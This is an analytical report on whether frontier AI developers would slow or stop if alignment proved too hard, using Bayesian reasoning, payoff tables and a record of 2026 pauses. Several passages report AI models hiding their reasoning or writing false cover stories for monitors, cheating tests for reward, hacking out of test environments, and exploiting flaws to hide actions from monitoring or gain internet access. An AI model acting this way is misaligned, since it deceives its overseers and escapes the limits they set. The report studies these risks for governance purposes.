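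The criticism returned in the autumn, when Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI advocacy group, included the policy in a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. Mowshowitz reproduced the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin objected that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it couldn't provide assurance about the risks. He also said that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", which is separate from its main policy, had no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. A model would be in the best position to sabotage research when used internally.

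Amodei replied with his own list, which included Anthropic's support for California's SB 53, its aggressive filters against biological misuse and its decision to delay the release of its Mythos model. Mowshowitz agreed that these had cost the company a good deal, though he thought other considerations had left it little choice in several cases. The list is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety. It doesn't answer Calvin's point about the policy, because the sacrifices a company has chosen to make when it could afford them are a poor guide to what it would do if it had to give up its place at the frontier.

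Anthropic went further on 30 November. As The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones.

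Anthropic's voluntary steps are evidence against the claim that it won't slow down at all without its competitors. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, pacing the frontier was "not something they will do on their own". Within five weeks, that was no longer quite right. But the size of the steps still reflects the policy's division between what Anthropic will do alone and what it recommends for the industry. Amodei recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. He called the company's voluntary actions first steps that it hoped to formalise over time.

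Anthropic may revise the policy again. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarised a TechCrunch report, Anthropic told investors that it was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models. It did not currently expect that it could safely let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight or understanding. If Anthropic committed to preserving human control regardless of what its competitors did, it would restore some of what it gave up in February.

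## Who would decide that alignment is too hard, and on what evidence?

A plan for what to do if alignment proves too hard depends on somebody reaching that conclusion early enough to make a difference. The companies' safety policies mostly address the narrower question of whether a particular model is safe enough to build or use.

### What would make Anthropic stop?

In November 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it was possible to build AI safely. But he did not say in that passage whose belief would count, or what evidence would change it. The "we" in his promise could mean Amodei himself, the founders, the board or most of the company's researchers, and they might well disagree.

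The Responsible Scaling Policy helps a little, because it names the people who decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. However, those assessments cover only the risks from Anthropic's own models. A failed assessment might not lead anyone to conclude that safe AI is impossible, and several models could pass even if it is impossible.

In practice, Anthropic's founders would probably decide. Mowshowitz concluded from the company's share prospectus that a special class of shares lets them largely run it indefinitely. He thought the Long-Term Benefit Trust looked like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. The founders understand the technology well, but they would be judging their own company. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and described recursive self-improvement as its core business plan. If the founders decided that nobody could build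 AI safely, they would have to give up that plan.

Amodei has changed his mind in public before. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that investing in risk prevention was not enough and that developers also had to slow the growth of capabilities. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. This counts in favour of his promise to stop, because it shows that evidence can move him towards caution. But nobody outside Anthropic could have said beforehand what would change his mind, and nobody outside it can say now what would convince him to stop.

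The decision to delay Anthropic's next model has a similar weakness. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, pointed out that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough for training to begin, and that no outsider can check the original date. It still accepted that Anthropic had moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Amodei wants to give outsiders more power through a law that would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), though this would again be a decision about one model.

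In his commentary on the November essay, Mowshowitz wrote that he saw no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or of why Amodei would find out if this were false, and then stop. Even someone who trusts Amodei to keep his word should worry about whether he would find out, because a sincere promise to stop is no use if he never learns that he was wrong.

Amodei was optimistic because he thought the risks of AI depend on how carefully people build and govern it, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. With the right choices, he wrote, "we can make them very small". Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, but accepted that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

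It is also hard to say what evidence would count against Amodei's view. If safety depends on care, any failure can look like a lack of care. When a model breaks out of its test environment, the obvious lesson is to build a better one. That may well be right for any single incident, but a company that explains every incident this way will never conclude that alignment is infeasible.

### Why a hard world can look like an easier one

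Anthropic was aware of this problem by 2023, when the Anthropic employee said in the discussion of *Core views* that the first goal in the most pessimistic scenarios was to recognise that we are in one. The concern was that easy safety techniques might appear to work and then fail in subtle or abrupt ways. One hope was that models would try to deceive people before they were good at it, so researchers could catch clumsy attempts in weaker models. Another idea was to deliberately supervise some weak models less, see whether misalignment developed, and study how it changed as the models became more capable. Both ideas depend on warning signs appearing while people can still recognise them.

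According to some reports, the signs are now getting harder to read. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, as performing better than earlier models but also being better at avoiding monitoring. Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies, described two ways good results could mislead.

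The first comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for passing tests. If cheating raises the score, training rewards it, and more capable models are better at cheating. The second concerns the step-by-step reasoning that models write before they answer, which researchers have relied on to catch dangerous plans. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely, or written a false "cover story" that would satisfy whoever was monitoring them.

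A model could do this without any long-term plan against its developers. It would only have to learn that certain situations tend to be tests and that certain answers do well in them.

Recursive self-improvement could make it harder to tell whether alignment is too hard. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors that models could pass flaws on to their successors, and that these flaws would be "difficult to detect or remediate". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* adds that the company said AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Prospectuses routinely list unlikely risks, so these warnings aren't forecasts. Still, Anthropic has acknowledged that it could lose the ability to gather the evidence its promise to stop depends on.

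### How much a clean test result is worth

A simple calculation shows how much a good test result should reassure a developer. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose that a developer starts out thinking there is a one-in-three chance that it is in a hard world. It then runs a set of safety tests on a new model. In an easier world, the model would pass with probability 0.9. In a hard world it would pass with probability 0.6, because misaligned models often recognise the tests or behave well when watched. The model passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the world is hard is now

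(1/3 × 0.6) / (1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.9) = 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4.

The clean result has lowered the probability of a hard world from 33% to 25%. This is only weak evidence, because a pass was fairly likely either way. A failed test would have been stronger evidence. Its probability is 40% in a hard world and only 10% in an easier one, so it would have raised the probability of a hard world to 67%.

If the tests were independent, ten clean results in a row would, with these numbers, bring the probability of a hard world below 1%. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it, in which case the tenth result adds very little to the first. Retraining a model until it passes creates the same problem, since the retraining may have taught the model about the tests.

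The 0.6, the chance that models in a hard world pass the test, matters most. If those models became so good at spotting tests that they passed 90% of the time, a pass would leave the probability of a hard world at one-third, where it started. If researchers had a test that such models passed only 10% of the time, perhaps because it examined their internal workings, a single pass would lower the probability to about 5%. The reports about hidden reasoning suggest that existing tests may be moving closer to the 90% case as models improve.

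### Who has to prove what

At 25%, the developer in the example has shown neither that alignment is feasible nor that it isn't, so whether it should continue depends on who bears the burden of proof. It would continue under the rule "stop when shown dangerous", because nobody has shown that alignment is hard, but it would wait under the rule "proceed only when shown safe", because one chance in four is far from safe.

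The rule "stop when shown dangerous" is very risky if alignment is hard, because the evidence may be ambiguous until very late. The first clear proof that people cannot control a system might be that they have lost control of it. Amodei's promise follows this rule, since Anthropic continues until it comes to believe that safe AI is impossible.

A rule of "proceed only when shown safe" would do harm mainly if alignment proved easier, because developers would then hold back a technology that would have been safe. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, during a long delay many people would die of diseases that AI could have cured. The delay might never end, because nobody knows how to prove that a system much cleverer than its testers is safe. If Anthropic is right that the most useful evidence comes from large models, a strict version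 of the rule would also stop researchers from collecting it.

Whether a developer should wait depends partly on the size of two losses: L, the loss from carrying on if alignment is hard, and B, the loss from waiting if it is easier. With a 25% chance that alignment is hard, carrying on has an expected loss of L/4 and waiting has an expected loss of 3B/4, so waiting is better whenever L is more than three times B. If L is human extinction and B is a few years' delay to new medicines, most people would wait. But the calculation assumes that waiting prevents L. If a rival builds the same system anyway, the developer may suffer both losses.

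Coxon put the burden of proof on developers. In his resignation thread, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that trying to "speedrun alignment" should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". Anthropic also puts the burden on developers by recommending that they make a "strong argument" that their models are safe, though it doesn't promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

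OpenAI has moved some way in the same direction. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 November that it now holds back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needs more time, and demands stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. It has also proposed monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing and why, as a test for the industry. This is better than waiting for proof of danger, but OpenAI still decides when its own evidence is strong enough.

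Developers could make either rule more credible by writing down in advance which results would change their minds. Anthropic might say, for example, that it would stop training larger models if several models in a row still hid their reasoning despite its best attempts to fix this. Such a list would have gaps, and Anthropic gave up fixed tests in 2024 partly because they go out of date. But even an outdated list would let outsiders ask why the company had carried on.

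### What insiders said in 2026

If alignment were proving too hard, the companies' researchers would probably be among the first to know. Several spoke publicly in September, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic on the 8th. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers describe the risk more mildly to the press.

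Coxon told CNN that there was currently no risk of extinction because existing models weren't intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He was afraid of systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them.

Hubinger made the same distinction. After giving his estimate of more than 10% in a reply to Coxon, he added in a follow-up that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Anthropic pointed to this follow-up when CNN asked for comment, according to Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’*. A third researcher, Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that there was still no reliable way to align these systems.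 Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quoted him as saying that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

None of the three employees said that alignment was infeasible. The risk of catastrophe depends on how hard alignment is, how fast developers go and whether anyone stops them. Someone who thinks researchers could solve alignment in twenty years may still put the risk very high because they expect superintelligence in three, while someone who thinks alignment is impossible may put it low because they expect governments to ban the technology. Hubinger's 10% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that alignment is hard. Estimates of this size aren't new. Nolan noted that in a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction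 or a similar disaster from losing control of AI at 10%.

This distinction matters for Amodei's promise, which depends on whether it is possible to build AI safely. Hubinger warns that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His warning does not trigger the promise, though it comes close to describing a world where alignment is hard and the solution arrives too late.

The November report brought some insiders closer to concluding that alignment is too hard. Mills's sources said many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, but others weren't convinced and said the companies should stop training new models entirely. Insiders also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a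 model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly.

It is hard to know how much weight to give these reports, because Mills's sources were unnamed and "many employees" could be a small share of either company. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* called the September warnings vague and impossible to validate, and mentioned the suspicion that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations. But it also said that ignoring people who see models the public doesn't would be reckless, which seems right to me. The reports are good evidence that many insiders are frightened, and weaker evidence about whether alignment is feasible.

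The insiders also disagree about how seriously executives take the risks. Marks said that more senior employees are more concerned. Several employees who spoke to Mills felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Both could be true if executives worry a lot but have got used to carrying on anyway. Either way, a researcher who concluded that alignment was infeasible would still have to convince the executives before anything stopped.

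### The case for carrying on

Developers can reasonably argue that the evidence so far supports continuing. In the summer of 2026, both Anthropic and METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models to be low. Nolan reported that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI also say more capable models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time. If alignment were hopeless, one might expect it to get visibly worse as models improved. If better models help solve alignment, as the companies hope, stopping now would mean giving up the companies' most promising research assistants.

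In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, cited by Infobae, said the signatories did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one if necessary. Many insiders have thus publicly taken the position that the danger is serious and that work should continue for now.

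Better behaviour from today's models is poor evidence about later ones. The executives accept that when a more powerful model does depart from its users' intentions, the consequences can be more severe. Models have also misbehaved in some tests. Marks pointed out that models from more than one developer had hacked out of test environments and into real companies without being asked.

The developers took those incidents seriously. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal system exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Resuming may have been the right decision, since engineers can fix a configuration error. But OpenAI was asking whether it had dealt with the incident, and it could answer that without learning whether alignment was too hard.

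## Can one developer slow down alone?

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and the company did not wait for its rivals to stop first. But if alignment proves hard, solving it could take years, and many employees of frontier developers think no company could hold back for nearly that long by itself. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the employees who signed the July letter to the US government acknowledged that no lab could slow down unilaterally because of "intense competitive pressure". If they are right, a developer that finds alignment too hard has little choice but to turn to governments or its rivals.

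### Why a lone pause might not help

The argument against pausing alone is that someone else would build the dangerous system anyway, perhaps a few months later. If Anthropic stopped training new models, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would still have the chips, money and researchers to train theirs.

When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February, it said that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. This is a reason for a developer to keep going only if it is more careful than those that would continue without it. Every frontier developer can believe this about itself, though it can't be true of all of them.

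A company that stopped would also lose influence over the others, and eventually the ability to do useful safety research. Amodei calls his strategy for using that influence a "Race to the Top". When a responsible practice at Anthropic attracts a recruit, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He thinks the strategy works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for one that is behind. The ability to do useful safety research would also decline gradually, because a company that stopped training would keep its existing models, and its researchers could learn from them for as long as they resembled its rivals' newest ones.

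The last premise is that an authoritarian state, in practice China, might take the lead. This was the first reason Amodei gave for calling a pause infeasible and undesirable.

The strength of these premises depends on how long the company pauses. Rivals gain little from a two-week pause but could gain a great deal from a two-year one. So the argument doesn't excuse a developer from pausing briefly, and showing that developers can pause briefly without falling far behind doesn't refute it.

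### Two payoff tables

Under these premises, developers face a collective-action problem. Trust may be enough to solve it, or they may need enforcement, depending on how much a developer would gain by racing while its rivals held back.

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to slow down or race without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below are illustrative and count both profit and safety. The developer's own payoff comes first and its rival's second.

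| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Developer races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here the developer does best by matching its rival. If the rival slows, the developer gets a payoff of 4 from slowing and 3 from racing. If the rival races, the developer gets 0 from slowing and 2 from racing.

Let p be the probability that the rival slows. Slowing is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Slowing is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3. A developer that thinks its rival is 50% likely to slow should race, because racing is worth 2.5 and slowing is worth 2, but at 80% it should slow, because slowing is worth 3.2 and racing is worth 2.8.

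Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither developer would gain by breaking an agreement that the other was keeping, so nobody has to threaten them with punishment. Each developer only needs good enough evidence that the other will slow down.

That evidence is harder to get with more rivals. Suppose a developer has four rivals, any of which could spoil the result by racing. The chance that all four slow down must then be at least two-thirds. If they decide independently, each must be about 90% likely to slow down, because 0.9⁴ is roughly 0.66.

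Now suppose that racing alone gives 5 instead of 3.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Developer races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Slowing is still worth 4p, but racing is now worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p, which is larger for every p. Even a developer that is certain its rival will slow gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers race and get 2, though both would prefer to slow together and get 4. Better information about the rival doesn't help, because the developer should race whatever it learns.

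If a regulator took more than 2 points from every developer that raced, slowing would be best whatever the rival did. If the regulator caught only half of the offenders, the penalty would have to be more than 4 points. A certain penalty of 1.5 points would be too small to work by itself, but it would turn the dilemma into an assurance game, in which slowing is best once the rival is at least 50% likely to slow. Even a fairly weak law could therefore be enough if the developers trusted each other to slow.

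Developers also make this choice more than once. Suppose each slows down as long as the other does, but races permanently if the other breaks the agreement. A developer that breaks it gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, while one that keeps it gets 4 every round. Keeping it does at least as well on average if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. But developers would have to notice when a rival was racing, and with recursive self-improvement the first to race might get so far ahead that there was no next round.

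### Which table fits AI?

Axios called the developers' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, because AI may be safer if everyone slows together but anyone who slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both tables. The tables differ in what a developer would do if it knew its rivals had slowed. We can learn little about this from public statements, because slowing together is better than racing together in both tables, so even a company that meant to break an agreement would have a reason to call for one.

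The money at stake suggests that developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company that kept improving its models while its rivals waited could take many of their customers.

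But some of the people who run these companies say they fear the race itself. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* quoted a September statement in which Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation before acting. If he means this, winning recklessly is worth less to him, and OpenAI's payoffs are closer to the first table.

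The developers may not all have the same payoffs. Suppose one company has the payoffs in the first table and its rival has those in the second. The rival will race whatever the first company does, so the first company does better by racing too. One developer that isn't worried about the risks could therefore keep all the others racing, even if they would all gladly have slowed down. Enforcement might then be necessary just for that developer.

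Both tables also assume that developers prefer slowing together to racing together. Amodei says he wants AI development to slow down, but it is less clear whether he would want a complete stop if everyone joined. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asked him to answer the blogger Scott Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. Mowshowitz presumed that Amodei would still think it bad, because of AI's benefits and because he believes that people can build it safely. If so, competitors' behaviour is not the main reason Anthropic does not stop completely.

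### If a catastrophe would kill everyone

Both tables treat racing mainly as a way to get ahead, but if alignment proves hard, the winner may die along with everyone else. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes the view that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". Adding a catastrophe to the second table shows when that view is correct.

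Suppose each developer would lose 100 points in a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is zero if both slow down, 10% if one races and 11% if both race. Subtracting the expected losses gives these payoffs.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer slows** | 4, 4 | −10, −5 |
| **Developer races** | −5, −10 | −9, −9 |

The prisoner's dilemma is now an assurance game. If the rival slows, racing adds one point of advantage but ten points of expected loss. If the rival races, racing too is still better, because it adds two points of advantage and only one point of expected loss. Slowing is best if the rival is at least 10% likely to slow, so the developers need far less trust than in the first table. If joining the race added more than two percentage points of risk, slowing would be best even if the rival were certain to race.

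These payoffs apply only to developers that believe the danger is real. A company that thinks the risk is negligible still faces the payoffs in the second table. Convincing evidence that alignment is hard could therefore partly substitute for regulation, because it would change what each company wanted to do. But such evidence may arrive very late, as the previous section showed.

The calculation also assumes that another racer increases the risk, but Anthropic's strategy depends on a careful one reducing it. Suppose a careless developer racing alone would have a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, but a careful competitor would lower this to 10% by spreading better safety methods. The careful company would then get −12 by slowing and −8 by racing, and racing would be better even if the company cared only about safety.

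The most important disagreement about slowing down alone may be whether a leading developer raises safety standards enough to make up for speeding up the field. The fear of extinction can't settle it. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which leaves less time for safety research, but he thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic is encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even its own safety standards are "woefully inadequate". If he is right about the standards, spreading them doesn't make up for the lost time.

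### Would stopping let China take the lead?

Amodei's concern about authoritarian states is common in Washington. When reporters asked Vice President JD Vance in September about calls for a pause, he replied that China was in a long-term AI race and that the United States had to stay ahead, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*. Axios reported that American labs and policymakers also worry that China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are catching up with American models.

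The risk that China would take the lead is a weak reason for a single company not to pause. If Anthropic stopped while OpenAI and Google carried on, the United States would still be ahead. China could take the lead only if most of the best American developers stopped. So a company can't argue both that its pause would be pointless because American rivals would carry on and that it would let China win. The exception would be a company far ahead of its American rivals, but Amodei says that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

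The argument is stronger against a slowdown by the whole American industry. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. If every American developer stopped for six weeks while China continued at the same speed, they would lose about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Stopping for a year would use up all of it.

Mowshowitz thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei believes, and doubts that Chinese developers would push the frontier much further if they caught up. He also points out that the United States has other ways to restrain China. Amodei supports one of these, export controls, while seeking cooperation on safety. If such controls lengthen the American lead, American developers could slow down for longer without losing it, though they might use the extra time to race each other.

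The argument is much weaker if alignment is hard. A government gains power from an AI system only if the system does what the government wants. If nobody can align very capable AI, China would not control such a system any better than an American company would. But China could still gain a military advantage from less capable systems that people can control, and Chinese leaders and American officials might not accept that alignment is hard. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios.

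### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work in 2026 without waiting for an agreement. A pause in August came after OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

| Developer and date | What stopped | Duration | Stated reason | Cost | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Hugging Face incident and signs of dangerous hacking ability in its Astra model | "Great cost and delays" to research | Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause |
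| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | To improve alignment and security | Unknown | OpenAI restarted its largest run and released GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access | "A real competitive cost" | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
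| OpenAI, late September | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still on hold on 18 November | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Unknown | Google released four models and Anthropic released two |
| Anthropic, November | First stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Security and alignment | Some of its lead | Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November |
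| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Use of each new frontier model in research on more capable ones | 14 days per model | To let people study the model first | Slower research for two weeks per model | OpenAI called for shared safety standards |

OpenAI's measures went beyond the two-week pause. On 20 July it shut down a service used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. On 7 August it said it would slow the development of Astra until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required this, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). So in at least one case, a company's written policy slowed its development without making that conditional on rivals slowing down too. The delay was short, though. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra*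 (2026) that its safeguards were good enough for release.

OpenAI sent teams of AI agents to attack its research environments before ending the September pause on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Some agents escaped and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses they had used.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but in October they said they had not verified this.

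Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope. This delay was closer to the alignment problem than the two training pauses were, because it depended on the model's behaviour rather than on repairs to OpenAI's systems. But holding back a release is a smaller sacrifice than halting research, because OpenAI can keep learning from a model it doesn't sell.

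Anthropic's summer pauses affected only parts of its work. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reported that Anthropic had stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and paused the higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In mid-September, TechRadar noted that none of the companies calling for a slower pace had named a future model that would be delayed as a result, but Anthropic named one in November.

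The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement directly. Amodei compared such a wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor from running out of control. Anthropic exempts safety work, and its researchers can presumably keep using older models for everything else. Anthropic therefore loses only the new model's advantage over the last one, for two weeks. That advantage will matter more if models come to do most of the research.

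### How much the pauses cost

Outsiders can't measure the cost of these delays well, because the companies have published few figures. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is very little for a frontier developer. Other costs were larger. OpenAI put a quarter of its production engineering projects on hold while it worked on security, according to its president, Greg Brockman, whom Business Today cited in *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI will keep paying for this monitoring after the pauses end.

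OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause had hurt it competitively, and that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs kept to comparable standards. It did not estimate how much the pause had hurt it.

The effect on Anthropic is a little clearer. In October, Amodei wrote that by holding back its Mythos model from February to June, the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches reported. This is the best evidence from 2026 that a leading developer loses ground by holding back. Anthropic still completed the largest stock-market listing on record that November, which is evidence that a leader can withstand the loss.

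Investors don't seem to have minded the six-week training delay either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it. Tech Trenches pointed out that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. Anthropic had also already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, before its shares began trading publicly. But if investors had thought six weeks would ruin the company, the price would probably have fallen.

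Events supported the premise that rivals would continue. After OpenAI announced its August pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both companies were taking precautions "but neither is stopping". Anthropic released a new model two days after OpenAI's September pause began. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to Amodei's proposals. A Google manager had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

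Rivals had little opportunity to join in, though. OpenAI announced its two-week pause only after starting it, and did not disclose until 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier. Rivals were also unlikely to reschedule a finished product to match a pause that lasted 11 days.

None of these cases shows that a company would bear a long pause. The training pauses lasted days or weeks, other research continued, and products still went on sale. A developer that stopped because alignment proved hard might have to wait for a scientific discovery, with no idea when it would come. If a company is three months ahead of its rivals, a six-week delay would cut its lead roughly in half, but a six-month delay would leave it three months behind. By then customers and researchers might be leaving, and the company would find it harder to pay for its computing power.

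The delays were also small compared with how much AI progress has sped up. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WSOC-TV reported. If Anthropic kept up that speed but stopped for six weeks each year, it would still progress about 1.8 times as fast as before. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

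### What a leader's pause does to its rivals

Rivals race partly because of what the leader is doing, but the argument against pausing alone usually treats their speed as fixed. If a leading developer speeds up the field by being ahead, as Amodei concedes, then pausing should take some pressure off its rivals. They would have more time to test their models before losing customers to a better one, and less reason to tell their investors and governments that they can't wait.

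This changes the calculation in both payoff tables, which so far assumed that the rival's choice doesn't depend on the leader's. Suppose the rival is 60% likely to slow if the leader slows first, but only 20% likely if the leader races. In the first table, slowing is worth 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 and racing is worth 2 + 0.2 = 2.2, so the leader should slow even though its rival is less than two-thirds likely to follow. In the second table, racing is worth 2.6, so it is still slightly better. If the rival were 80% likely to follow, slowing would be worth 3.2 and would be better there too. A leader with enough influence can therefore escape the prisoner's dilemma without a regulator, as long as its rivals see what it does before they decide.

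Anthropic's "Race to the Top" depends on this kind of influence. If rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices to compete for staff, they might also copy a pause. Mowshowitz pointed out that, by Amodei's account, a company can still lead on safety from second place, so Anthropic might not lose all its influence by falling slightly behind. However, a rival may sacrifice little by copying a safety practice, while copying a pause means giving up a chance to overtake the leader. A pause could even encourage rivals to speed up, especially if they thought the leader was in trouble and its customers were looking for alternatives.

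Rivals are also less likely to follow if they suspect the leader's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic's June call for developers to slow or pause came days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to list its shares. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic was then offering to pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. It would not have to give up anything until they acted, so they could learn little from the offer about what it was willing to sacrifice.

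The November delay was a stronger signal because Anthropic did not wait for anyone. But Anthropic tied any extension to its own progress on safety, and did not offer to wait longer if OpenAI or Google joined. A leading developer could learn more about its rivals by announcing a pause in advance, with a start date and a minimum length, and promising to extend it for as long as they held back too. If they refused, it would lose a few weeks, a delay that both OpenAI and Anthropic withstood in 2026.

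## What agreements have developers proposed, and could anyone check them?

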